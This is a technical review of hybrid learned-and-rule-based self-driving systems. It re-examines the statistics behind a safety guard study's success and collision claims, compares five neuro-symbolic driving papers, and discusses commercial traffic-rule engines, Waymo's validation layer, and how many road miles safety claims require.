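The collision rule takes its safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. If the vehicle ahead is moving in the same direction, the guard requires a gap of at least

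d = v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vδ

Here v is the car's speed and w is the speed of the vehicle ahead. Their assumed braking rates are a and b, respectively, and δ is the delay before the car's brakes act. The car needs a gap equal to the distance it travels during the delay and while braking, minus the distance the vehicle ahead travels while braking.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of half a second. For a refrigerator lying in the road, w is zero and the safe distance is 12.5 + 5 = 17.5 metres. If the obstacle is a van driving away at 4 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to 16.5 metres.

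For an oncoming vehicle, the guard uses the closing speed c in a simpler formula, c²/(2a) + cδ. If the van approaches at 4 m/s, the closing speed is 14 m/s and the safe distance is 31.5 metres. This distance ensures that the car stops before any collision, but the van may still keep coming and hit it.

Suppose the radar detects the refrigerator when it is only 12 metres away. The highest speed from which the car can stop in that distance is 8 m/s, because 8²/8 + 8 × 0.5 = 12. If the guard converts this speed into a pedal limit as its red-light rule does, with a scaling constant of 5 m/s, the limit is (8 − 10)/5 = −0.4, or 40% of full braking.

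The guard then replaces the network's command x₀ with the closest allowed command x, the one that minimizes ½‖x − x₀‖². This calculation is simple because each rule limits either the pedals or the steering. The guard lowers the pedal command to the strictest limit and keeps the steering within its own limit. If the network outputs a throttle of 0.3 and steering of 0.1, the car brakes at 0.4 and the steering stays at 0.1.

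*Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, used a theorem prover to show that cars following the longitudinal part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety never collide under an idealized model of motion. The proof does not automatically apply to the guard. In this example, at exactly 8 m/s and 12 metres from the refrigerator, the pedal limit is zero, so the car would coast, although the formula assumes that it starts braking at 4 m/s² after the delay. The guard uses cautious braking rates and an emergency limit at close range to make up for such lags. These may be enough in practice, but Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do not prove it.

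They do state that the corrections are safe only if perception reports the hazard correctly, and promise to quantify this limit. Their results include examples of success and failure but no detection rates.

### The results

| Test | Driving score, no guard | Driving score, guard | Success, no guard | Success, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fail2Drive*, unfamiliar | 79.5 | 80.0 | 70.7% | 81.3% |
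| *Fail2Drive*, familiar | 90.2 | 86.7 | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Bench2Drive | 94.5 | 89 | 99.0% | 94.8% |

The guard raised the success rate on unfamiliar routes and lowered both scores everywhere else. Each *Fail2Drive* row covers 100 routes with three drives per route, so the success rates on unfamiliar routes correspond to 212 successes in 300 drives without the guard and 244 with it.

These routes are unfamiliar because of their objects and events. The streets may not be new to the driver, since all the routes are in CARLA's Town13, where Nguyen and colleagues collected some of their training data. When they tested TFv6 on long routes in that town, a version trained on Town13 data got a distance-adjusted driving score of 14.65, while a version trained without it got 4.04. The guard study therefore provides little evidence about performance on new streets.

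### What "15%" and "up to 53%" mean

The guard raised the success rate from 70.7% to 81.3% of drives. This is a gain of 10.6 percentage points, or 15% of 70.7, though a reader could easily take "improves success by 15%" to mean a rise to 85.7%. The guard also cut failures by 36%, from 29.3% to 18.7% of drives. All three ways of stating the change are correct, but readers need the absolute rates to see how often the guarded car still fails.

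Relative figures can also make a loss look small. On Bench2Drive, the success rate fell by only 4.2%, but the failure rate rose more than fivefold, from 1.0% to 5.2%.

The 53% refers to collisions with pedestrians, which fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes. In 300 drives, that is 19 collisions without the guard and 9 with it. This was the largest relative reduction of the three collision types:

| Collision with | No guard | Guard | Change | 95% interval, if drives are independent |
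|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 19 | 9 | −53% | −78% to +3% |
| Fixed object | 45 | 23 | −49% | −68% to −18% |
| Vehicle | 14 | 10 | −29% | −68% to +58% |
| All three | 78 | 42 | −46% | −62% to −24% |

The counts follow from the published percentages, and the intervals use the standard formula for a ratio of two rates. With so few pedestrian collisions, the data are compatible with both a reduction of more than three-quarters and no reduction. The 46% fall in all collisions is less striking but much better supported, so it would have been a better headline result. The total assumes that no drive had more than one type of collision.

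### Why 300 drives are fewer than 300 tests

Those intervals treat every drive as a separate test, but the guard study ran each route three times with different random seeds, which change details of the traffic. Three drives past the same painted wall are hardly independent evidence. All four drivers that Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed scored zero there, so changing the seed made no difference.

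However, using the same seed does not always produce the same result. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine's results diverged.

If ρ is the correlation between drives on the same route, three drives per route carry as much information as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent ones. This changes the interval for the gain in success considerably:

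| Correlation between drives on a route | Equivalent independent drives | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3.9 to 17.4 points |
| 0.5 | 150 | 1.1 to 20.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | −1.1 to 22.4 points |

If the drives on each route always agree, the interval for pedestrian collisions runs from an 88% reduction to an 82% increase, which is so wide that it is almost useless. The interval for the reduction in all collisions still excludes zero, but only just, running from 3% to 70%.

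The 100 routes are also clustered into 17 scenario classes, with about six routes in each. The guard gained the equivalent of 11 routes, so completely solving two classes could account for the whole improvement. Results for each class would show whether the guard helps in unfamiliar scenes generally or mainly in a few kinds, such as those with walls or blocked roads.

### A paired test for each route

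Both versions of the car are supposed to drive the same routes, but the intervals above don't take this into account. Routes that are easy for both versions, or impossible for both, provide no evidence about the guard. A paired test uses only the routes where the outcome differs between the two versions.

In an invented example with one drive per route with and without the guard, the car succeeds on 71 of 100 routes without it and 81 with it. The guard might have fixed 13 routes and broken 3. If it had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. It might instead have fixed 25 and broken 15, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Both cases give the same totals, so we can't tell from the published averages which kind of result the study found.

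This method is McNemar's test. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, applies it to 8,000 matched cases and also reports intervals for the paired changes. With three drives per route, the tester can use a bootstrap instead. A program draws 100 routes at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all six drives of each chosen route together. It calculates the gain, repeats these steps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

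People who test language models face the same problem when they ask a model the same question several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing paired differences whenever two models answer the same questions, and the software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of related answers.

Even a paired test on *Fail2Drive* would evaluate only one trained network, because the guard study used a single set of released weights. *MOVER* (2026) compares driving methods across three training seeds, with 220 simulated routes for each. With only three seeds, its 95% intervals must extend 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, compared with about 2 in a large sample.

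### The unguarded car came from a leaderboard

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe their comparison as paired and attribute every difference to the guard. But on *Fail2Drive*, only the guarded scores come from their own drives. They took the unguarded scores from TFv6's entry on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

The network weights were the same, but the software versions, settings or computers may have differed. For example, TFv6 normally runs with three small hand-written aids, which can be switched off. One of them makes a blocked car creep forward. When Nguyen and colleagues switched off all three, TFv6's Bench2Drive driving score fell only from 95.2 to 94.4. The aids might matter more on *Fail2Drive*, where the car sometimes has to wait behind an obstacle.

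The researchers could easily fix this by rerunning the same software with the guard switched off, on all 200 routes with three seeds each. That would take 600 short drives and also supply the route-by-route results needed for a paired test.

Such a rerun is worthwhile because the two papers report different success rates for TFv6 on Bench2Drive. The guard study reports 99.0% without the guard, but Nguyen and colleagues, who developed TFv6, measured 86.8%, averaged over three trained networks. The expert that taught TFv6 reached only 96.6%, even though it receives true simulator data. But the driving scores in the two papers are nearly the same, at 94.5 and 95.2.

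The 99.0% also conflicts with the benchmark's definitions. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, Bench2Drive ignores slow driving in both scores, so a successful route always earns 100 points. The average driving score can't be lower than the success rate, yet the guard study reports a driving score of 94.5 and a success rate of 99.0%. The 99.0% also doesn't match a whole number of successes in one, two or three runs of the benchmark's 220 routes. Perhaps the study defined success differently or left out some routes. The guard probably did reduce performance on Bench2Drive, because both scores fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

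### How the generalization gap shrank

According to the study, the guard nearly halved the relative drop in combined score from familiar to unfamiliar routes. This score, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, fell 18.4% without the guard, from 91.7 to 74.8, and 9.8% with it, from 89.4 to 80.6.

The second calculation starts from a lower familiar score, which the guard itself caused. Measured against the unguarded car's familiar score, the loss is

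(91.7 − 80.6) / 91.7 = 12.1%

So the guard reduced the loss by about a third, from 18.4% to 12.1%, by improving driving on unfamiliar routes. The rest of the apparent improvement, from 12.1% to 9.8%, comes from worse driving on familiar ones. A guard that lowered the familiar score to 80.6 would have eliminated the gap without helping anyone.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues warn that a small gap must be read together with the starting score. They also wrongly claim the smallest loss of any learned driver. In the original *Fail2Drive* results, Orion lost 7.7% and TCP 9.1%, although both drove much worse overall.

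### The cost of caution

The guard can only slow the car or reduce its steering, so it makes the car safer but slower. Timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The share of routes with a minimum-speed infraction, which CARLA records when a car is much slower than the surrounding traffic, rose from 72.3% to 92.0%.

The car might therefore have avoided some of the collisions merely because it drove more slowly. The study reports no comparison with an equally slow car without the rules, and no test that switches off each of the five rules in turn to show which ones matter.

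Whether the guard is worth its cost depends on how often the car meets unfamiliar scenes. If the guard gains G points on unfamiliar routes and loses L points on familiar ones, it breaks even when the share of unfamiliar routes is L/(L + G):

| Measure | Gain, unfamiliar | Loss, familiar | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both from *Fail2Drive* | 10.6 | 1.0 | 9% |
| Success, with the loss from Bench2Drive | 10.6 | 4.2 | 28% |
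| Driving score, both from *Fail2Drive* | 0.5 | 3.5 | 88% |

The first row is the most favourable, but its loss of 1.0 point represents only 3 fewer successes in 300 drives. If the drives are independent, the true effect could range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 3. With a loss of 5 points, the break-even share would be 32%.

Probably far fewer than 9% of journeys on ordinary streets resemble a *Fail2Drive* scenario, so by this calculation the guard would make the car slightly worse on average. But every route in these benchmarks, even the familiar ones, contains a staged hazard. The guard should rarely intervene on an uneventful drive, so both its harm and its benefit would be smaller.

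The calculation also counts a timeout and a collision as equally bad. Suppose that on 100 familiar routes the guard prevents two collisions and causes three timeouts. Success falls by one point, but the guard is worth having if a collision is more than 1.5 times as bad as a timeout. Success would also fall by one point if the guard prevented no collisions and caused one timeout, but then the guard would only do harm.

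### Does the driving score undervalue a cautious stop?

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues blame the nearly unchanged driving score on the metric. They argue that a car that crashes after a long drive can outscore one that waits for a gap that never opens.

The scoring rules support this. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, so a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route gets 50 points, which is more than the 40 points for a car that stops after 40% of the route and waits until time runs out.

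Bulat and colleagues found the same problem in a test where two parked cars blocked the road. SimLingo, a learned driver that never stopped, had an average driving score of 52.2, while the drivers that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6. But BridgeDrive, which also never stopped, scored only 36.1, so drivers that never stop do not consistently score higher.

On long routes the bias can reverse. Each infraction reduces the score for the entire route, so a car can sometimes score higher by stopping early, as Nguyen and colleagues note. A car that stops after 60% of a route without an infraction gets 60 points. If it continued to the end but hit a pedestrian and a vehicle, it would get 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 points.

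The scores also allow a rough estimate of how much caution lowered the driving score on the unfamiliar routes. Preventing 10 pedestrian, 22 fixed-object and 4 vehicle collisions should raise the score by about 4.8 points if those drives were otherwise perfect, but the reported gain was 0.5. Unfinished routes and penalties for slow driving probably account for most of the difference. The guarded car's driving score (80.0) was lower than its success rate (81.3%), so the driving score here must include some penalty that the success rate does not, most likely the one for slow driving.

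The guard looks best on success rate, but that metric has the same weakness as the driving score because it gives zero for both a collision and a timeout. The success rate rose because the guard prevented more failures than it caused. Nearly every *Fail2Drive* route can be completed safely, as shown by the rule-based expert's success rate of 95.3% on the unfamiliar ones. A timeout on these routes is much better than a crash, but it usually means the car missed a safe way to continue.

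Bulat and colleagues separate sensible stops from needless ones by measuring "decision accuracy", which averages the share of passable situations in which the car passes without contact and the share of impassable ones in which it stops. A car that always stops scores 0.5. Unguarded TFv6 scored 0.60, the highest of the learned drivers, and the rule-based expert scored 0.74.

A guard could help with only some of TFv6's errors in these tests. When turning left across oncoming traffic, TFv6 waited at only 6 of 29 gaps that were too short, and a rule about closing speed might have made it wait at the others. But it also failed to pass in 20 of 36 drives where a vending machine and two bins stood at the edge of an open road, which a guard that can only restrict commands cannot correct. In another test, TFv6 hit a vending machine in all 36 drives although there was room to pass, and a guard could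 at best have turned those collisions into unnecessary stops.

A safety layer that can also propose manoeuvres does not necessarily involve the same trade-off. When Huang and colleagues added their driving skills to SimLingo, its success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 67% to 89% and its driving score from 85.1 to 95.2. They developed the first stage of their system on the same benchmark, so the gains would probably be smaller in new scenarios. Even so, both scores rose clearly, whereas the guard barely changed the driving score on unfamiliar routes.

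## What other hybrid driving studies claimed and what they tested

The guard study reports a 15% higher success rate and up to 53% fewer collisions, and it includes enough numbers for a reader to check most of them. Many papers on hybrid driving are harder to check. This section compares five studies with very different designs on the same points: what the summary claims, whether the system actually drove, whether any test conditions were unfamiliar, what happened without the symbolic part, and how much the results varied between runs.

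This report has already introduced two of the five studies. Wei and AbdAlmageed built the planner in which a language model writes rules and a logic solver chooses a decision, and *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* trains a network on the decision traces of rule-based planners. *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Context-Aware Decision Making in Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Khan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) combines traffic rules, a network that predicts movement, and a program that learns by trial and error when to accelerate, brake or turn. *Dynamic Path Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Elrasas, Ehab and colleagues) uses Logic Tensor Networks to train small networks that set a car's throttle, brake and steering. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah, 2026) trains a car to brake for pedestrians who step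 out from behind a parked vehicle.

| Study | Claim | Type of test | Unfamiliar test data | Symbolic part removed? | Runs and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 98% accuracy in driving decisions | 50 episodes based on recorded drives | None named | Rewards "before" and "after" rules, method unexplained | No spread |
| Elrasas and colleagues | Car "effectively followed road lanes, avoided obstacles, and adhered to speed limits" | Open-loop scores; drives in CARLA without scores | New town for steering only, not scored | Yes | No spread |
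| Asodia and colleagues | "improved policy robustness and safety-related performance metrics" | Closed-loop, one crossing scenario | Denser crowds, possibly also used in training | Yes, for both inputs and rewards | 100 episodes per setting, no spread between trainings |
| Wei and AbdAlmageed | "comprehensively outperforms state-of-the-art baselines" | Mostly open-loop, one closed-loop benchmark | Turns, described as out-of-distribution | Yes | Three trainings for the main result, one for the ablation |
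| *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* | Smaller path errors on its own simulated benchmark | Open-loop | New scenes of the same kind | Yes | No spread |

Four of the five studies clearly describe comparing their system with a version that lacks the symbolic part. But none of the five reports testing its system on a named condition excluded from training, which is the minimum needed to support a claim about generalization.

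### Two claims that the tests mostly support

In Asodia and colleagues' scenario, a van or a smaller vehicle hides part of a crossing, and a pedestrian steps out as the car approaches. The system controls only the car's speed. One network labels every pixel of the camera image, and software turns these labels into a symbolic description of each road user, including its type, its position and what is next to it. The description might include the fact that a pedestrian has a crossing below them in the image. The system encodes this description as a list of 2,048 numbers and adds it to ordinary learned image features.

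Rules also affect the reward during training:

reward = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + smoothness

The safety term is a penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed divided by its distance from the pedestrian, plus an extra penalty for a collision. The efficiency term rewards speed, and the smoothness term penalizes sudden changes in speed. Three rules raise the safety weight w_s, for instance when a vehicle hides the crossing, and three raise the efficiency weight w_e, for instance when the crossing is clear. The car does not apply these rules while driving.

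The table shows the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal without a collision. Each figure averages 100 episodes with a partly hidden pedestrian and 100 with a fully hidden one. Light traffic means 10 pedestrians, and dense traffic means 50, of whom 40% run and 40% cross unexpectedly.

| Version | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Image features and symbolic description, rule-based reward | 99% | 96% |
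| Image features only, rule-based reward | 97% | 87% |
| Symbolic description only, rule-based reward | 87% | 68.5% |
| Image features and symbolic description, older risk-based reward | 97.5% | 90% |

In dense traffic, adding the symbolic description raised the success rate by 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 14 points if the episodes are independent. The rule-based reward raised it by 6 points over the older reward, with an interval of 1 to 11. Both improvements are probably real for these trained networks, but the study reports no repeated training runs, so random initialization could explain part of the differences.

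In a further experiment, Asodia and colleagues removed two of the three safety rules, and the car collided in at least 97% of dense-traffic episodes. When they also removed two efficiency rules, the success rate recovered to about 84%, so the missing safety rules alone cannot explain the collisions. A likely reason is that removing only safety rules made the reward favor speed too heavily over safety, and removing both kinds of rules restored the balance. Anyone who adapts this reward to another kind of crossing would have to check that balance again.

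The summary's claim of better robustness "across varying traffic densities and occlusion levels" is fair for this one scenario. The results don't establish robustness to unfamiliar crowds, because the paper does not specify which densities the car met in training. Training only with 10 pedestrians and testing with 50 would test this. Asodia and colleagues point out that no version succeeded every time, that the reward weights fluctuated near busy crossings, and that in one example the car briefly started to move while people were still crossing.

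The main claim of *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* is also close to what the study tested. The researchers ran three rule-based planners in simulated scenes and chose the most reliable one for each type of scene. They recorded the planner's active constraints, the manoeuvres it evaluated and the one it selected, then converted this record into text. They trained a vision-language model to generate the text and then the car's path.

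For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the paths alone. With three cameras, the average distance between the predicted and target paths over three seconds was 0.47 metres without the text and 0.26 metres with it. With eight cameras, the text reduced it from 0.54 to 0.26 metres. A shorter version of the text, which gave the decisions but not the detailed reasons for them, provided nearly all of the benefit, with averages of 0.28 metres for three cameras and 0.27 metres for eight.

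The abstract attributes these results to "our simulator-generated benchmark", and the limitations section states that the tests were open-loop and that the model inherits its teachers' weaknesses. Those weaknesses matter because the target path in each test is the one a rule-based planner chose, so a model that exactly copied a planner's mistake would get a perfect score. One of the three teachers, PDM-Closed, lost almost half its score in the new cities of *Shift & Drift*. The test set (15% of 520 scenarios, or about 78) comes from the same collection as the training scenes, so it cannot show whether the model would do any better in those cities.

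The paper's stronger claim, that the reasoning is "structurally coupled to motion generation by construction", is true only of the training examples. The trained network could write "yield to the pedestrian" and then produce a path that does not yield. A tester could check for this by changing "yield" to "proceed" in the generated text and measuring whether the path changes, but the main results measure only errors in the path.

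The reason the text helps is also uncertain. The researchers attribute the benefit to the planner's logic, not to the model simply writing more. The success of the short version supports this, but text of the same length from an unrelated scene would be a stronger control. If that text also reduced the error, the extra computation would explain part of the gain.

### Two claims that go much further than the tests

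Khan and colleagues write that their model can "generalize safe driving practices to novel environments". They used the Lyft Level 5 dataset, which contains more than a thousand hours of recorded urban traffic, and ran 1,000 training episodes and 50 test episodes. They do not name any street, object or behaviour that appeared only in the test. "Novel" can therefore mean, at most, that the model had not seen the test episodes before.

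It is also unclear what "98% accuracy" means. If it is the share of individual decisions that were correct, it needs to be compared with a trivial strategy. In a dataset where the right action is to keep going 95% of the time, a car that always keeps going is 95% accurate. If the figure refers to whole episodes, it means 49 successes out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to almost 100%.

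The reported prediction errors are inconsistent. With an average absolute error of 1.2, the average squared error must be at least 1.44 (1.2 squared), but the paper reports 0.02. The results for all four comparison methods have the same problem. The two columns may use different units, although the paper's formulas apply both measures to the same predictions.

The comparison methods are hard to identify. For these, Khan and colleagues cite the paper that introduced the Lyft dataset, a paper on learning to play Atari games, a survey of motion prediction, and a method for assigning passengers to shared cars. A reader cannot tell from these references what software produced the comparison figures, or whether it was trained on the same data.

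The evidence that the rules helped is a table of rewards before and after "symbolic reasoning". The reward for red-light violations rises from 80 to 95. But the learning program receives only +1, 0 or −1 for its behaviour, and its average reward in training reaches about 19, so it is unclear what scale the table uses. The study also reports only five safety violations for its system, while its chart of test collisions shows up to five in a single episode. It does not explain whether a collision counts as a violation.

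None of this proves that the system drives badly, since a good system can be inadequately reported. Khan and colleagues list tests in more varied traffic and in real situations as future work, which describes what remains to be shown more accurately than their statement about novel environments.

Elrasas and colleagues describe their experiment much more clearly, so the gap between claim and test is easier to see. Their summary presents a neuro-symbolic path planner that keeps to speed limits, and the text adds that continuous predictions ensure "adaptability to unpredictable scenarios". The system contains no traffic rule. Its only logical statement is that, for every training example, the network's output should equal the recorded command. The degree to which this statement is true is

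truth = 1 / (1 + 0.5 × error)

If the recorded throttle is 0.6, the network outputs 0.4, and the brake output is correct, the error is 0.2 and the statement's truth value is 0.91. Training pushes this value towards 1, which is ordinary learning from examples written in the notation of logic.

The network for throttle and brake receives only two numbers, the car's speed and the distance to any obstacle within 30 metres. It doesn't receive the speed limit, so it can only reproduce the speeds of CARLA's autopilot, which it was trained to imitate. The researchers had set the autopilot to ignore traffic lights. Nothing in the network's inputs or training would make it stop at the red light in this report's first example unless something was in the way.

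The researchers trained this network on 15 minutes of driving in one CARLA town with 100 other vehicles, then ran it in the same town with 50. The steering network did face a change, from training on an almost empty map with a long highway to driving in the busier town. However, the researchers don't report how many routes, collisions or lane departures there were in these drives. Their scores measure only how closely the outputs match recorded commands.

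Those scores support the narrower claim that the method learns from less data. With 500 training examples, its throttle and brake error was 55.6% lower than the same network's with an ordinary loss function. The advantage was 6.9% with 1,000 examples and 17.8% with 2,000, and had practically disappeared by 20,000. This uneven pattern suggests that chance affects the results considerably, and repeating the training several times at each size would show how much. The logical formula also penalizes small errors differently from the usual squared error. A control with a similar penalty not derived from logic would show whether the framework contributed anything else.

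Elrasas and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power restricted how many vehicles they could simulate, and they propose adding logical statements that enforce specific rules. Adding these statements would allow a proper test of whether symbolic knowledge makes this planner more robust.

### How summaries outrun results

The study by Wei and AbdAlmageed falls between these two pairs. It includes three training runs, an ablation and a closed-loop test, but its wording repeatedly goes beyond what these showed, in ways common in the field.

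The paper treats difficult scenes as unfamiliar. It calls its turning scenes an "OOD dataset" (out-of-distribution), but they come from nuScenes, the same collection of recorded drives as the training data, and the planner has separate learned candidate paths for going left, right and straight. Turning is harder than driving straight, and probably rarer in the data, but the planner was trained to do it. To make turns unfamiliar, the researchers would have to remove some kind of turn from training, such as left turns across oncoming traffic.

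Another practice is to report changes in rare events as relative percentages, as the guard study did with its "up to 53%". Wei and AbdAlmageed report a 22.2% lower collision rate on the full validation set. The rate fell from 0.09% to 0.07% of predicted time steps, or one fewer collision per 5,000 steps. The standard deviation over three training runs was 0.01 percentage points, and SparseDrive, an older system in the same table, had a rate of 0.08%. On the turning scenes, the rate fell much more, from 0.32% to 0.07%.

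Papers also credit the logic with improvements that the ablation only partly supports. Besides the logic, this planner has a physical model of how a car moves, and the researchers tested the two additions separately with one training run each:

| Version | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original learned planner | 0.60 m | 0.09% |
| With motion model | 0.58 m | 0.11% |
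| With logic | 0.49 m | 0.11% |
| With both | 0.48 m | 0.08% |

The logic accounts for most of the improvement in distance, but it reduced collisions only when combined with the motion model. Wei and AbdAlmageed acknowledge this and conclude that each part depends on the other. The numbers fit that conclusion, but differences of 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points from single runs are weak evidence. The ablation covers the full validation set, so it does not show which part produced the larger gain on turns.

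The best-scoring version, tested in open loop, was too slow to drive a car. Its language model wrote new rules for every frame, which took about a second each time, while nuScenes supplies a frame every half second. The stated speed of ten frames per second excludes this step. The closed-loop version refreshed its rules less often, so it was in practice a different system. It succeeded in 22% of runs, against 18% for the learned planner. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −4 to +11 points. The researchers acknowledge that real-time performance remains a challenge.

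The most important overstatement, which concerns the whole argument for hybrid systems, is Wei and AbdAlmageed's claim that their logic engine allows safer decisions in rare situations "without relying on training data coverage". The networks that supply the engine's facts and turn its decision into a path do need training data, even though the engine itself does not.

Other studies describe their work in terms of driving but address tasks that come before it, such as scene understanding. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Coordination as a Bridge*, present a hybrid architecture for "reliable autonomous driving scene understanding". It combines reports from several sensors into a single description, which a language model uses to answer questions. They tested object detection, consistency and question answering on recorded data. Such tests can show that a description is better,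 but a car using it may still choose the wrong action.

Literature reviews are of limited help in sorting these claims. Manas and Paschke group methods by how they represent and use knowledge, and discuss each group's strengths and weaknesses, but they do not compare how researchers tested the methods. They conclude that adaptability across diverse conditions needs further validation. A review that filled in the table at the start of this section for every published system would be more useful to a regulator, because it would show how many robustness claims rest on a named shift and a closed-loop test.

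### Machine-readable traffic law as a product

Companies are now selling the symbolic part of these systems to manufacturers. In January 2024, the German car-parts supplier HELLA (2024) announced that it would develop a "Traffic Rule Engine" with the testing organization TÜV Rheinland. The software was to contain local traffic regulations, updated over the air, and TÜV Rheinland was to help with approval.

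A later product, Ignite.Drive, uses RDFox, a reasoning engine from Oxford Semantic Technologies. The company grew out of research at the University of Oxford, and Samsung bought it in 2024, according to IT Brief UK. Felix Kortmann, the technology chief of Forvia Hella's Ignite business, told Computer Weekly that the product lets manufacturers "generate deterministic evidence that demonstrates safe and compliant vehicle behaviour" for European approval. *Autonomous Vehicles*, Oxford Semantic Technologies' marketing for the engine, makes a broader claim, that RDFox "will overcome any challenge thrown at it".

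The companies' public descriptions mostly explain what kind of evidence the software produces. Kortmann's November 2026 conference talk, *Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance*, refers to "proof trees and decision logs". A proof tree lists the facts and rules that led to a verdict. For example, it might record that the light was red, that the law requires a stop at a red light, and that the car stopped, so it complied. An engineer or accident investigator can use it to see exactly which rule the software applied, but it doesn't measure how often the verdict is correct.

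"Deterministic" means only that the same facts always produce the same verdict. If the engine relies on the car's own perception and the car runs a red light it failed to detect, the log will show no violation, however often the engine is rerun.

The law can also be translated incorrectly, even if the engine applies the translation perfectly. Traffic laws contain terms such as "appropriate speed", which someone has to interpret in metres and seconds. Kortmann's talk describes a systematic way to handle ambiguity and resolve conflicts between rules. To check the translation, a manufacturer would still need to have lawyers or traffic police independently judge a sample of real situations, then compare their verdicts with the engine's.

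Over-the-air updates let a manufacturer respond quickly to changes in the law, but a new rule may depend on a concept that the perception network has never had to identify accurately. For instance, a rule about school buses is of little use if the network classifies them all as lorries.

The company's description of a talk at the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo in June 2026 is more careful than the promise of "safe" behaviour. It presents compliance with traffic law as a complement to functional safety and the safety of the whole system. To support the stronger promise, a manufacturer could publish how often the engine's verdicts match the judgements of people who watched independent video of the same drives. It would need separate figures for familiar and unfamiliar streets, and for violations the engine missed and lawful manoeuvres it wrongly rejected.

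## Evidence from public roads

Driving on public roads exposes a car to streets, weather and people that its developer did not choose. A long record of such driving can show that a complete system is safe in its operational design domain, but it rarely shows which part of the system makes it safe. Evidence about rare events such as deaths also accumulates very slowly.

### Which deployed cars combine learning with rules

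Few robotaxi companies call their systems neuro-symbolic, but some use a similar structure. Waymo is the most useful example because it publishes its mileage and crashes in a form that others can check. In a statement on Waymo's safety page, David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said he hopes other companies will do the same.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large network that combines camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. The system also produces an explicit list of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which serve as its concepts. A separate layer then checks each proposed path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving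 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer applies "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" as a backstop.

Waymo's validation layer resembles the safety guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added to TransFuser v6, but Waymo calls it "AI-based" and uses reinforcement learning in it, so it is not simply a set of rules that an engineer can read. Waymo also calls the layer independent, yet in the 2025 description the same decoder produces both the paths and the "signals for trajectory validation". If the shared perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, the plan and the check may both fail to account for them. Neither description specifies whether the layer has any perception of its own.

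Waymo has been removing hand-designed parts from the rest of its system. It has replaced many specialized modules with a few large models, so that data determine what matters "rather than brittle human priors". It keeps the final check because even the best AI models "still hallucinate", as Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has also promoted explicit checks. Its researchers proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the source of the safe-distance formula in the guard study.

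Waymo's record is evidence about one hybrid design, but weak evidence that rules make a car safer, because the company compares its cars with human drivers, not with the same cars without rules. Lidar, detailed maps, remote staff and limits on where the cars drive may all contribute to the result. Waymo could help separate these effects by publishing how often the rule layer rejects a path and what happens in simulation when engineers switch it off.

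### How much driving a claim needs

If a car fails at an average rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is e^(−rn). When r is 3/n, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. After n miles without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, applied this reasoning to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, they found that a car would need 275 million miles without a death to match this rate with 95% confidence:

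3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is better than human drivers can take many more miles. A car with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would need roughly 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving any improvement.

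Companies can show a reduction in injuries with far less driving than a reduction in deaths, because injuries are more common. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death. A company whose cars had no such crashes would need to drive about 0.8 million miles to show a lower rate than humans for injury crashes, and about 14 million for crashes with a serious injury or death.

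The calculation ignores everything known about the car before it drove. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher argues that this is unrealistic because nobody would develop such a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence in advance. Engineers should instead ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

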